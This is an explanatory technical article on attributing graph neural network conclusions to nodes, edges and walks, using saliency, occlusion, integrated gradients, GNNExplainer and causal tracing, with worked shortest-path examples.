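# Saliency Maps, Concept Activation Vectors and Causal Tracing for Graph-Structured Reasoning

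## What does it mean for a node or an edge to influence a conclusion?

Graph-structured reasoning means reaching a conclusion by combining information along the nodes and edges of a graph. Examples include predicting a property of a molecule from its atoms and bonds, and planning a route by adding up the lengths of roads. Much of the machine learning on graphs uses graph neural networks (GNNs), which give every node a vector of numbers and update it using the vectors of the node's neighbours. A prediction at one node can therefore depend on every node within a few steps of it, but the prediction alone does not show which nodes mattered.

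Saliency maps, concept activation vectors and causal tracing come from work on image classifiers and language models, but they can also help with graph-structured reasoning. Applying them to graphs raises the easily overlooked questions of which graph the scores belong to and what "influence" means.

### Three kinds of system

The simplest case is a GNN that receives a graph as its input. *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2017) used such networks to predict 13 quantum properties of molecules, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. The usual numerical method takes about an hour for a molecule with nine atoms heavier than hydrogen, and the networks ran some 300,000 times faster. The drawback is that the networks learn the functions that combine the atoms' vectors during training, so nobody has a written description of them.

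In a second kind of system, a person has specified the reasoning steps. In a weighted argument graph, for example, nodes are claims, edges are relations of support or attack, and a stated formula calculates each claim's strength from the strengths of the claims that support or attack it. Classical shortest-path algorithms are also systems of this kind. Every intermediate number has a known meaning, so the only open question is how much each part contributed to the conclusion.

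Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers construct a graph from this text afterwards, with a node for each sentence and an edge wherever a later sentence depends on an earlier one. *Thought Anchors* (2025) estimates these edges by suppressing the model's attention to one sentence (attention is the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier text) and measuring the effect on each sentence that follows. The edges are therefore estimates that can be wrong, whereas the bonds of a molecule are part of the input.

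### Message passing

Gilmer and colleagues showed that at least eight earlier models fit one scheme, which they called message passing. One round of it takes two equations:

$$m_v^{(k)} = \sum_{u \in N(v)} M_k\big(h_v^{(k-1)},\ h_u^{(k-1)},\ e_{uv}\big)$$

$$h_v^{(k)} = U_k\big(h_v^{(k-1)},\ m_v^{(k)}\big)$$

The letter $v$ stands for any node, $N(v)$ for the set of its neighbours, and $u$ for one of those neighbours. The vector $h_v^{(k)}$ is what node $v$ holds after $k$ rounds; at the start it contains only the node's input features, such as the chemical element of an atom. The term $e_{uv}$ describes the edge, for instance the type of bond. The message function $M_k$ turns the two node vectors and the edge description into a message. The sum adds up all messages that arrive at $v$, and the update function $U_k$ merges this total, $m_v^{(k)}$, with the node's old vector to produce the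 new one. After the last round, $K$, a readout function $R$ turns the final vectors into the output:

$$\hat{y} = R\big(\{h_v^{(K)} : v \in G\}\big)$$

where $G$ is the whole graph. If the question concerns a single node, the output comes from that node's final vector alone. After $K$ rounds a node can hold information from nodes up to $K$ steps away, and from no further.

The sum in the first equation can be replaced by other operations. *MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026), a study of how GNNs carry out classical algorithms, allows any operation that ignores the order of the neighbours, including the mean, the maximum and the minimum. This choice matters a good deal for influence, because a sum includes every message, while a minimum over single numbers keeps only the smallest and discards the others, even if they are only slightly larger.

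### A small road map

A small example graph has nodes s, a, b and t and four directed edges: s→a with weight 2, a→t with weight 3, s→b with weight 4, and b→t with weight 2. The conclusion is the shortest distance from s to t. The route through a has length 2 + 3 = 5 and the route through b has length 4 + 2 = 6, so the conclusion is 5.

The Bellman-Ford algorithm finds this number without listing the routes. Each node keeps an estimate $d_v$ of its distance from s, and in every round $k$ it checks whether a neighbour offers something shorter:

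$$d_v^{(k)} = \min\Big(d_v^{(k-1)},\ \min_{u \in N(v)} \big(d_u^{(k-1)} + w(u,v)\big)\Big)$$

Here $w(u,v)$ is the weight of the edge from $u$ to $v$, and $N(v)$ contains the nodes with an edge into $v$. *Latent Space Representations of Neural Algorithmic Reasoners* (2023) gives the update in this form, with the node's own previous estimate inside the minimum. In *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025) get the same effect by giving each node an edge of weight zero to itself.

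The source starts at 0. Every other node starts at a number larger than the sum of all edge weights, which means "not reached yet". The weights here sum to 11, so 12 would be enough, but the table uses 1000, as He and colleagues do in their experiments.

| | s | a | b | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 |
| Round 1 | 0 | min(1000, 0 + 2) = 2 | min(1000, 0 + 4) = 4 | min(1000, 1000 + 3, 1000 + 2) = 1000 |
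| Round 2 | 0 | min(2, 0 + 2) = 2 | min(4, 0 + 4) = 4 | min(1000, 2 + 3, 4 + 2) = 5 |

After $k$ rounds, each estimate is the length of the shortest route with at most $k$ edges. The estimate for t is still 1000 after the first round because no edge leads directly from s to t. A third round would not change any estimate.

Each part of this procedure corresponds to a part of the message-passing scheme. A node's vector is a single number, its estimate. The message along an edge is the sender's estimate plus the edge's weight. Each node takes the minimum of its incoming messages instead of their sum, and the update keeps the smaller of that minimum and the node's old estimate. The readout returns the estimate at t.

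*What Can Neural Networks Reason About?* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2019) uses this match to explain why GNNs learn shortest paths well. A GNN has to learn only the one-line step inside the loop, while an ordinary multi-layer network would have to learn the entire loop. *Graph Neural Networks are Dynamic Programmers* (2022) develops the match for dynamic programming in general, the family of algorithms that solve a problem by combining solutions to smaller problems of the same type.

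Resemblance in structure does not prove that a trained network runs the algorithm. Nerem and colleagues proved that it does in one case, for GNNs with minimum aggregation and a training loss that penalises every non-zero parameter. If such a network gets close enough to the lowest possible loss on a small, carefully chosen set of graphs, it carries out the Bellman-Ford steps on graphs of any size, with an error proportional to the gap between its loss and the minimum. The road map can therefore represent two of the three kinds of system, a written-out rule and a trained network, and in both cases the correct account of the computation is available for comparison.

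### Three graphs, and one ambiguous name

"The edge from a to t" is less definite than it sounds.

In the *input graph*, the graph the system reasons about, it is one of four edges. The *message-passing graph* is the input graph unrolled over the rounds, with one copy of each node per round. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025) defines it for one target node and keeps only the copies from which information can reach that node by the last round. For t after two rounds, that leaves all four nodes at the start, the copies of a, b and t after round 1, and t alone after round 2. These eight copies are connected by ten edges, including those from a node to its own next copy. The edge a→t appears twice, carrying the useless message 1003 in round 1 and 5 in round 2. The edge s→a appears once, because information that reaches a in round 2 would need a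 third round to reach t.

An explanation can therefore give a→t one score or two. He, Rafiey and colleagues call the first kind of explanation input-level and the second layerwise. A layerwise explanation can show when a piece of information passed and which route it took, but there are more scores to read.

The *model computation graph* is a separate graph that describes the network itself. He, Jenne and colleagues define it as a directed graph whose vertices are parts of the network, such as neurons, with an edge wherever the output of one part feeds into another. Their two-layer network for two Bellman-Ford steps has 18,240 edges in this graph, whether its input is a road map with four nodes or one of their test graphs, which have up to 200. Because a GNN applies the same neurons at every node of the input graph, each neuron has many activations for a single prediction, unlike in a network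 that processes its input once as a whole.

Two networks can match in everything visible in the first two graphs and still differ in the third. Nerem and colleagues describe a GNN with five parameters that performs one Bellman-Ford step. Two inner weights multiply the sender's estimate and the edge's weight, an outer weight multiplies the minimum, and two further parameters shift the results. With all three weights at 1 and both shifts at 0, the network performs the step correctly. With both inner weights at 2 and the outer weight at ½, it returns the same distances on every graph, but the minimum is twice as large before the outer weight is applied.

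Papers use the phrase "computation graph" for both of the last two graphs. In *GNNExplainer*, one of the earliest methods for explaining the predictions of GNNs, Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019) use it for the message-passing graph, as do He, Rafiey and colleagues. In research on circuits (small parts of a network that carry out a given behaviour), it means the wiring. He, Jenne and colleagues warn of the clash in a footnote. Jesse He is the first author of both of the He papers, which use the phrase in different senses.

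### Three tools

*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) sorts methods for understanding neural networks into families. Saliency maps fall under attribution to inputs, concept activation vectors under concepts, and causal tracing under internal mechanisms.

A saliency map scores each part of the input using the derivative of the output with respect to that part. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed such maps for image classifiers to rank an image's pixels by their influence on a class score. On a graph, a saliency map ranks nodes or edges by how much the conclusion would change if their values changed slightly.

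Concept activation vectors were developed because saliency maps explain image predictions in terms of pixels, and people do not think in pixels. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) collected examples of a concept, such as photographs of striped things, and found a direction in a layer's activations that separates them from random examples. They then measured how sensitive the prediction "zebra" is to a move in that direction. For a molecule, the corresponding question might be whether a prediction depends on the presence of a ring anywhere in it.

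Causal tracing, also known as activation patching, copies an internal state from one run of a model into another and measures the effect on the output. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) added noise to a language model's representation of the name "Space Needle", then restored one original internal state at a time to find which ones brought back the answer "Seattle". This identifies the internal states that carry what the conclusion needs. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same procedure to models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right.

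### Four senses of influence

"Influence" has at least four meanings in this literature, so two tools that disagree about an edge may be measuring different things, and neither is necessarily wrong.

*Sensitivity* is the rate at which the output changes under very small changes to a node's features or an edge's weight. Saliency maps measure it, and concept activation vectors measure it along the direction of a concept. Because sensitivity is local, it can be zero for a node or edge whose removal would change the conclusion.

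*The effect of removal* is the difference between the output with a part and the output without it. If the conclusion fails without the part, the part is *necessary*. Ying and colleagues apply this to graphs. If deleting a neighbour or an edge sharply lowers the probability of the prediction, its absence is a good counterfactual explanation. However, what counts as removal has to be decided for each case. On a road map, setting an edge's weight to zero does the opposite of removing it, because the road then adds nothing to a route's total weight. Inside a network, setting a component's output to zero can put the network into a state unlike any that occurs in normal use. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for inspecting the models that score a language model's answers, uses zeroing only when there is no second input to supply a replacement value.

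To test *sufficiency*, we instead keep only the part and check whether the conclusion stays the same. GNNExplainer mainly tests sufficiency, since it searches for a small subgraph on which the network still makes its original prediction with high probability. In causal tracing, restoring a clean state in a damaged run tests sufficiency, and putting a damaged state into a clean run tests necessity.

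*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives an example in which the two tests give different answers. A model recognises the words "Nobel" and "Peace" in combination. An attention head passes on information about the first word, and a neuron in the next layer combines it with the second. Damaging the word embeddings, the head or the neuron makes the behaviour fail, so all of them are necessary. In a damaged run, however, only the neuron brings the behaviour back when restored alone, because it is downstream of the others and already contains their combined result.

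When influence means *share of the output*, the scores must add up to the output. He, Rafiey and colleagues prove that they do in linear GNNs, which have no non-linear function between rounds. The scores of the edges in any one round sum exactly to the output, and removing several edges from that round changes the output by exactly the sum of their scores. For example, if a node adds 4 from one neighbour and 3 from another, the output is 7, and removing either edge lowers it by that edge's share, 4 or 3.

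Most networks are not linear, so the separate effects of removing nodes or edges need not sum to the effect of removing them together. Suppose a conclusion rests on two facts and scores 1 when it holds and 0 when it fails. If it needs both facts, removing either one lowers the score by 1, and the two effects sum to 2. If either fact is enough, removing just one changes nothing, and the effects sum to 0. Ying and colleagues give an example from graphs, in which an edge matters only when another path exists to close a cycle with it. In such cases the contribution belongs to the pair, and any division between the two is a convention.

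A related mistake is to read percentages as shares of a total. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* reports the percentage of lost probability that a restored state recovers. This measures sufficiency, so two successive states on the same path could each recover everything, and their scores would add up to 200%.

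## How can gradients score the nodes and edges of a graph?

A derivative measures the effect of a very small change. A pixel can become slightly brighter, but an edge in an ordinary graph is either present or absent. Computing a saliency map over edges therefore requires giving each edge a number that can change gradually.

### Edge masks and edge gradients

The usual choice is an *edge mask*, a number $\omega$ between 0 and 1 that multiplies the message sent along the edge. In a network that adds up its messages, the total arriving at node $v$ becomes

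$$m_v = \sum_{u \in N(v)} \omega_{uv}\, M(h_v, h_u, e_{uv})$$

With every mask at 1, the network computes what it computed before. With a mask at 0, the message along that edge is zero. The values in between correspond to no real graph, but they join the two cases smoothly, so the output has a derivative with respect to each mask. He, Rafiey and colleagues define the *edge gradient* of the edge from $i$ to $j$ as

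$$\mathrm{GRAD}_v(i,j) = \frac{\partial\, \Phi(v;G)}{\partial \omega_{ij}} \quad \text{at } \omega_{ij} = 1$$

where $\Phi(v;G)$ is the output at node $v$ for the input graph $G$. For the node that adds 4 from one neighbour and 3 from another, the masked output is $4\omega_1 + 3\omega_2$, and the edge gradients are 4 and 3. A single backward pass, the standard procedure for computing derivatives in a neural network, gives the scores of all edges at once. Removing edges one by one takes a separate run of the network for each.

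The same idea is often expressed through the adjacency matrix, a table with a 1 for every pair of nodes that share an edge and a 0 for every other pair. Derivatives can be computed for the zeros as well as the ones, so *Inference Attacks Against Graph Generative Diffusion Models* (2026) ranks existing and missing edges together by the absolute value of the derivative of the network's training loss. A missing edge scores high if adding it with a small weight would change the loss a lot. Taking the absolute value hides whether an edge supports a prediction or counts against it.

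The edges of the road map already have numerical weights, so we can differentiate with respect to them directly. The conclusion is min(2 + 3, 4 + 2) = 5. If s→a becomes 0.1 longer, the conclusion rises to 5.1, so the derivative is 1, and the same holds for a→t. Making s→b or b→t slightly longer changes nothing, because the route through b is already longer than the minimum. The saliency map is therefore 1 on the edges of the shortest route, s→a and a→t, and 0 on the other two.

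This map is valid only near the actual weights. If s→a grows by more than 1, the route through b becomes shorter and the scores swap. If it grows by exactly 1, the routes tie and the derivative doesn't exist, because lengthening s→a further wouldn't change the shortest distance but shortening it would.

Edge masks give different scores on the same map. A mask multiplies the whole message, which is the sender's estimate plus the edge weight. The message along s→a is 0 + 2 = 2 and the useful one along a→t is 2 + 3 = 5, so the derivatives with respect to the masks are 2 and 5. The edge nearer the target gets a larger score here because its message includes more accumulated distance. The two roads therefore matter equally if we measure the effect of an extra kilometre, but not if we measure the effect of scaling a message.

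### The first heat maps for graph networks

Nodes are easier to score than edges, because their features are already numbers. In 2019, Pope, Kolouri and colleagues, in *Explainability Methods for Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, carried saliency maps and several related methods over from image classifiers. An image can be treated as a grid-shaped graph with pixels as nodes, so the formulas needed little change. The saliency of node $n$ for class $c$ is

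$$L^c_{\text{Gradient}}[n] = \left\| \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial X_n}\right) \right\|$$

where $y^c$ is the network's score for the class and $X_n$ is the node's feature vector. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so only features whose increase would raise the class score count. The bars stand for the length of the resulting vector, which turns many derivatives into one number per node.

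Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, uses the vectors inside the network instead of the input features. Let $F^l_{k,n}$ be the $k$-th number in node $n$'s vector after layer $l$, and $N$ the number of nodes. Grad-CAM first averages the derivative for each position $k$ over all nodes, then uses these averages as weights:

$$\alpha^{l,c}_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial F^l_{k,n}}, \qquad L^c_{\text{Grad-CAM}}[l,n] = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^{l,c}_k F^l_{k,n}\Big)$$

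Suppose that three atoms have the final vectors (3, 1), (1, 4) and (0, 0), and that the model computes the class score by doubling each atom's first number, subtracting its second, and averaging the results. The atoms then contribute 5/3, −2/3 and 0, which add up to a class score of 1. Grad-CAM applies ReLU to these contributions, so the second atom's score becomes 0 and the other two stay the same.

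A high Grad-CAM score at the last layer applies to an atom's representation after message passing, so the feature responsible may have come from an atom several bonds away. The input gradient avoids this problem because it is taken with respect to each atom's original features.

Pope and colleagues tested the methods on three sets of molecules and two sets of scene graphs, whose nodes are the objects in a photograph. Removing the nodes that the gradient method marked lowered accuracy the most on average. On the molecules, though, its maps marked more than 99% of the atoms, so accuracy may have dropped largely because so little was left to classify. Its maps for two opposite classes were also almost identical, with a difference below 1 on a scale of 0 to 100, while Grad-CAM at the last layer scored at least 99.99 on every dataset.

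### What counts as an absent edge?

Occlusion avoids derivatives altogether and measures the effect of removal directly:

$$\mathrm{Occ}_v(i,j) = \Phi(v;G) - \Phi(v;G \setminus (i,j))$$

where $G \setminus (i,j)$ is the graph without the edge from $i$ to $j$. The formula looks as if it leaves nothing to decide, but on the road map at least three operations could pass for removal. We can delete the edge, set its weight to 0, or set its edge mask to 0 so that its message is zero. The table gives the new distance from s to t after changing one edge; the original answer is 5.

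| Change to one edge | s→a | a→t | s→b | b→t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete it | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Set its weight to 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Set its message to 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Deleting s→a raises the answer from 5 to 6, while setting its weight to 0 lowers the answer to 3, so the two occlusion scores have opposite signs. Deletion and the gradient both give the edges through b a score of 0, but the other two operations make these edges appear important, because a zero-weight edge would make the route through b the shortest. A zero message is the worst choice here because the minimum selects zero over any positive number, so a zero message into t makes t appear to be at the source. Deleting an edge is equivalent to making it infinitely long, or in this case to giving it any weight large enough that the route is never used.

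Adding single-edge scores also does not give the effect of deleting those edges together. Deleting both s→a and a→t gives 6, the same as deleting either alone, because one deletion already closes the route. Adding the two separate effects would predict 7.

Trained GNNs have a subtler version of the problem. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) distinguishes structural deletion, which takes the edge out of the graph and recomputes everything that depends on the graph, from message suppression, which keeps the edge but sets its message to zero. Suppose a node averages three messages, 9, 6 and 3, and we remove the edges that carry 9 and 6. Structural deletion gives a mean of 3/1 = 3. Message suppression gives (0 + 0 + 3)/3 = 1, because the sum is still divided by three. If the node summed its messages instead, both operations would give 3.

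Di Mauro and colleagues prove that the two operations always give the same output if that output depends only on the nodes' final vectors and two other conditions hold. First, adding a zero message must never change the combined value. Second, the factor applied to a message must not depend on which other edges exist. The graph isomorphism network (GIN), which adds up messages without scaling them, meets these conditions. Taking the mean of the messages violates the first condition, and so does taking the minimum, as the road map showed. The graph convolutional network (GCN) violates the second, because it scales each message by the number of neighbours at both ends. Attention-based networks such as GATv2 also violate the second, because their attention weights sum to 1 over a node's neighbours, so removing one neighbour raises the weights of the rest.

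This affects gradients as much as deletions, because an edge mask can enter the computation before or after the scaling factors. Lowering the mask imitates structural deletion in the first position and message suppression in the second. Di Mauro and colleagues used integrated gradients (explained below) to rank edges both ways, then removed each ranking's top edges both ways. In nine of the 11 combinations of a dataset with GCN or GATv2, each ranking produced the larger total change in output under the kind of removal it was built for. In all nine combinations with GIN, the two kinds of removal agreed to within rounding error. Only three of the 11 combinations used GATv2, all on molecules, so they provide little evidence about attention networks in general.

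Removing an edge also requires choosing whether to remove one direction or both. A GNN treats an undirected edge as two directed ones, so removing one direction leaves messages flowing the other way. When Di Mauro and colleagues treated the two directions of each edge as one unit, the matching pattern held in all 11 combinations. The choice between structural deletion and message suppression depends on the question. Structural deletion is closer to what we mean when we ask whether a molecule would still be toxic without a certain bond, although the resulting molecule may be chemically impossible. Message suppression is closer when we ask whether the network used the information that passed along the bond.

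### Integrated gradients

A simple way to turn a sensitivity into a contribution is to multiply it by the size of the input:

$$\text{gradient} \times \text{input}_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

where $F$ is the function the network computes and $x_i$ is one of its inputs. On the road map, using the weights as inputs, this gives 2 for s→a, 3 for a→t, and 0 for the other two edges. The scores sum to 5, the conclusion.

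The product is still zero wherever the derivative is zero, even if the input was essential. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the output is 1 entirely because of $x$, but the derivative is 0. Their remedy, *integrated gradients*, starts from a baseline input $x'$ that stands for absence, moves in a straight line to the actual input, and adds up the derivatives along the way:

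$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ is the fraction of the way from $x'$ to $x$. The scores sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient evaluations. The scores depend only on the function the network computes, not on how the network implements it. The two versions of the five-parameter Bellman-Ford network, one with its inner weights doubled and its outer weight halved, would therefore get identical scores.

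The baseline brings back the problem of the absent edge. For image classifiers, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image. The road map has no such obvious choice, and different choices give different scores:

| Score | s→a | a→t | s→b | b→t | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, weights from 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Integrated gradients, weights from 12 | −10 | −9 | 0 | 0 | −19 |
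| Integrated gradients, edge masks from 0 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 5 |

In the first row, the baseline is a map on which every road has length 0. The route through a is shorter at every point between this baseline and the real map, so its two edges receive all of the attribution. In the second row, every road starts at length 12, which is longer than all four real roads together, and the baseline distance is 24. The scores are negative because changing the roads to their real lengths shortens the distance, and s→a now has the larger effect.

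The last row is the most surprising because it gives two fifths of the total to a route that the algorithm does not use. With all four edge masks at $\alpha$, the route through a delivers $\alpha(2\alpha + 3)$ to t, and the route through b delivers $\alpha(4\alpha + 2)$. The calculation is correct and the scores are complete, but the second number is smaller when $\alpha$ is below ½, so the derivatives in the first half of the calculation belong to the route through b.

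Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a similar case, the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated gradients give all the credit to $x_1$. The Shapley-Shubik method, which averages over every order in which the inputs could switch from baseline to actual value, gives each input half. They call a preference for either result somewhat subjective, but also argue that integrated gradients are the only method of their type with certain desirable properties. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers later found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and replaces them with characterisations based on other sets of axioms. Even a valid uniqueness proof would not show which baseline to use.

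*Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Simpson, Millar and colleagues, 2025) replaces the straight-line path with paths through the graph. The method starts from a node as far as possible from the one being explained and follows the shortest paths between them. At each step, it multiplies the difference between the features of successive nodes by the derivative of the output, so it uses only feature vectors that occur in the graph. Completeness holds along each path separately.

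They compared this with ordinary integrated gradients on four synthetic datasets. Removing the nodes that ordinary integrated gradients marked with a baseline of zero should have lowered the network's confidence, but raised it on all four, by an average of between 0.04 and 0.18. That counts against the zero baseline, but the test removed nodes by setting their features to zero, so it also treated zero as absence. On Cora, a network of citations between papers, a baseline with random noise did slightly better than the new method. The method also keeps the edges fixed, so it does not define a baseline for a missing edge.

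Gradients can be useful despite these difficulties. *Quantitative Evaluation of Explainable Graph Neural Networks for Molecular Property Prediction* (Rao, Zheng and Yang, 2021) compared explanations on molecules and found that gradient times input and integrated gradients generally gave the best ones. The paper first divided each bond's score equally between its two atoms.

### GNNExplainer: learning the mask

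Ying and colleagues had argued in 2019 that gradient methods were not suitable for graphs, because the derivative with respect to a discrete edge can be very large but only over a very small interval. Searching directly for the best small subgraph is not practical either, since 20 edges already allow more than a million subgraphs. GNNExplainer instead gives every edge a mask and adjusts all the masks together, in small steps, so that the network keeps its original prediction while using as little of the graph as possible. As He, Rafiey and colleagues write it, the usual form minimises

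$$\mathrm{CE}\big(Y_v, \Phi(v; G_S(\Omega))\big) + \alpha\,\|\Omega\|_1 + \beta\, H(\Omega)$$

where $\Omega$ contains all the edge masks. The first term, the cross-entropy, is small when the masked graph $G_S(\Omega)$ still leads to the original prediction $Y_v$. The second adds up the masks, so it penalises large explanations. The third, an entropy, is largest when masks are near ½ and so pushes them towards 0 or 1. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the penalties. At the end, a threshold removes the edges with low masks.

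GNNExplainer also relies on gradients, because it adjusts the masks by gradient descent, which moves each one according to the derivative of this objective. For example, a node might add contributions of 4, 0.5, −1 and 0 from its four neighbours and predict the positive class because the total, 3.5, is above zero. The masked total is $4\omega_1 + 0.5\omega_2 - \omega_3$. Raising $\omega_1$ or $\omega_2$ makes the prediction more certain, so both masks go to 1 if the size penalty is weak enough. Lowering $\omega_3$ also makes the prediction more certain, so that mask goes to 0. The fourth edge has no effect on the prediction, so the size penalty takes its mask to 0 as well. The learned masks are therefore 1, 1, 0 and 0, while the edge gradients are 4, 0.5, −1 and 0. The masks show which edges support the prediction but not how strongly, and they don't distinguish evidence against the prediction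 from irrelevant edges.

He, Rafiey and colleagues prove two results of this kind. For a two-class network with one linear layer that adds up messages, the best explanation consists of exactly the edges with positive contributions. For deeper networks, they need the stronger assumption that the derivative with respect to an edge's mask has the same sign at every value from 0 to 1. The score for the predicted class then only rises or only falls as the mask increases, so the best mask value is 1 if the derivative is always positive and 0 if it is always negative. This result treats each edge separately and ignores the penalties, so it doesn't establish anything definite about edges that matter only in combination. Ying and colleagues gave such edges as one reason for learning all the masks together.

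To test this, He, Rafiey and colleagues used a task that another group designed in 2021 to study negative evidence. Each graph has 2,000 nodes, of which 10 are red, 10 are blue and the rest are grey. A network with one linear layer learns to predict without error whether a node has more red or more blue neighbours. If the answer is red, edges to red neighbours are evidence for it, edges to blue neighbours are evidence against it, and edges to grey neighbours are irrelevant. The correct explanation is therefore known for every node.

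They compared explanations by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of scores are proportional. GNNExplainer's masks had an average similarity of 0.9979 to a trivial rule that gives an edge 1 if its gradient is above 0.001 and 0 otherwise. They then reran GNNExplainer with the target class reversed, so that it kept the evidence against the original answer, and subtracted the second set of masks from the first. The differences had a similarity of 0.9741 to the raw edge gradients, so two rounds of optimisation recovered roughly what one backward pass had given. The network satisfies the theorem's assumptions and they chose the penalties to match it closely, so these results confirm the theory in its own setting but are not evidence about networks in general. On a harder task, predicting a node's distance from the nearest infected node with a four-layer network, the similarity to positive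 gradients was 0.8472.

They also checked how often the assumption about signs holds in networks trained on real data, by lowering the edge masks from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.05 and recording whether each edge's gradient changed sign. In node classification, such as assigning a topic to a paper in a citation network, only a small percentage of edges changed sign, slightly more in networks that were more non-linear. In graph classification, such as deciding whether a molecule causes mutations, almost all edges did. The graph classifiers also averaged over all nodes at the end and had an extra normalisation step, either of which might explain some of the difference.

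A gradient at mask 1 is therefore a reasonable guide to the whole interval for many node classifiers, but a poor one for these graph classifiers. GNNExplainer's masks still resembled the positive gradients in graph classification, which He, Rafiey and colleagues attribute to its penalties. This resemblance does not show that either method is right. Di Mauro and colleagues found that restarting GNNExplainer on the same graph often produced only weakly correlated rankings, and in a pilot test with up to 1,600 optimisation steps they could not confirm that the ranking had settled.

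### When a gradient equals a removal

For one class of networks, the gradient with respect to an edge's mask exactly equals the effect of removing the edge, provided the edge has a separate mask for each round of message passing. Suppose a node starts with the value 3 and has an edge to itself that passes the value on unchanged for two rounds. With a single mask $\omega$ for both rounds, the output is $3\omega^2$. Its derivative at $\omega = 1$ is 6, but removing the edge lowers the output by only 3. With separate masks, the output is $3\omega^{(1)}\omega^{(2)}$. When both masks are 1, the derivative with respect to each is 3, which matches the drop in output from removing the edge in that round.

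He, Rafiey and colleagues prove that this agreement between layerwise gradients and layerwise occlusion holds for every linear GNN that sums its messages and has no constant terms. Each edge copy occurs at most once on any path through the message-passing graph, so the output changes linearly with that copy's mask, and the gradient equals the total change in output as the mask goes from 0 to 1. The scores within one round sum to the output for the same reason, and the argument also leads to methods that assign credit to whole paths.

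Most trained networks contain ReLU or a similar function between rounds, and the proof does not cover them. He, Rafiey and colleagues extend the sum over a round's edges to ReLU networks, but only on average, and only if each ReLU unit is active with the same probability and independently of the others. This assumption is unlikely to hold in a real network, where the same messages determine which units are active. In their experiment with infected nodes, the layerwise gradients and removals were still very similar in all four layers.

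An edge's gradient can differ from the effect of removing the edge. For example, if a single ReLU unit receives the messages 2 and −3, they sum to −1, which ReLU turns into 0. Small changes to either message leave the output at 0, so both edge gradients are 0. But removing the edge that carries −3 raises the output to 2.

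## How can a whole chain of edges be given credit?

A conclusion that takes several rounds of message passing depends on chains of edges, and a list of edge scores doesn't show which edges belong to the same chain. Suppose nodes x, y and z send messages to a node m, which sends messages to p and q, which send theirs to the target t. Node m holds two numbers. The message from x adds 5 to the first, and the messages from y and z each add 3 to the second, so m ends up with (5, 6). Messages can depend on the type of edge, and here the edge to p passes on only the first number and the edge to q only the second. The target adds the numbers it receives and gets 5 + 6 = 11.

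| Round | Edge scores |
|---|---|
| 1 | x→m 5, y→m 3, z→m 3 |
| 2 | m→p 5, m→q 6 |
| 3 | p→t 5, q→t 6 |

Gradients and removal agree on these scores, and the scores in each round add up to 11. The highest-scoring edges of the three rounds form the route x→m→q→t, which contributes nothing because x affects only the number that q never receives. The routes x→m→p→t, y→m→q→t and z→m→q→t contribute 5, 3 and 3.

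Combining the edge scores differently would not help, because different route contributions can produce the same edge scores. If x had sent (2, 3) and y and z had each sent (1.5, 1.5), every edge score in the table would be the same, but x→m→q→t would contribute 3, more than any other route, so the scores have to be computed for whole routes from the start.

### The path decomposition

In a linear GNN that adds up its messages, the new vector of node $j$ is a sum over its neighbours:

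$$h_j^{(k)} = \sum_{i \in N(j)} J_{ij}^{(k)}\, h_i^{(k-1)}$$

where the matrix $J_{ij}^{(k)}$ contains the derivatives of $j$'s new vector with respect to $i$'s old one. Each old vector is itself a sum of the same form. Substituting round by round, from the output at node $v$ back to the input features, gives

$$\hat{y}_v = \sum_{(j_0, \dots, j_K = v)} J^{(K)}_{j_{K-1} j_K} \cdots J^{(1)}_{j_0 j_1}\, h^{(0)}_{j_0}$$

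This is the chain rule applied to the message-passing graph. The sum runs over all sequences of nodes that lead to $v$ in $K$ rounds. These sequences are called *walks* rather than paths because they can revisit a node or stay at one for a round. Each term is the score of one walk, and an edge's score in a given round is the sum of the scores of all walks that use it in that round. For example, the edge m→q gets 0 + 3 + 3 = 6.

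The decomposition also works for many non-linear networks. In *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks*, Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2020) prove that such scores sum exactly to the output if the network uses functions like ReLU and has no constant terms. This requires no assumption about how often the ReLU units are active, because the derivatives use each unit's actual state for the given input. The scores still need not match the effect of a removal.

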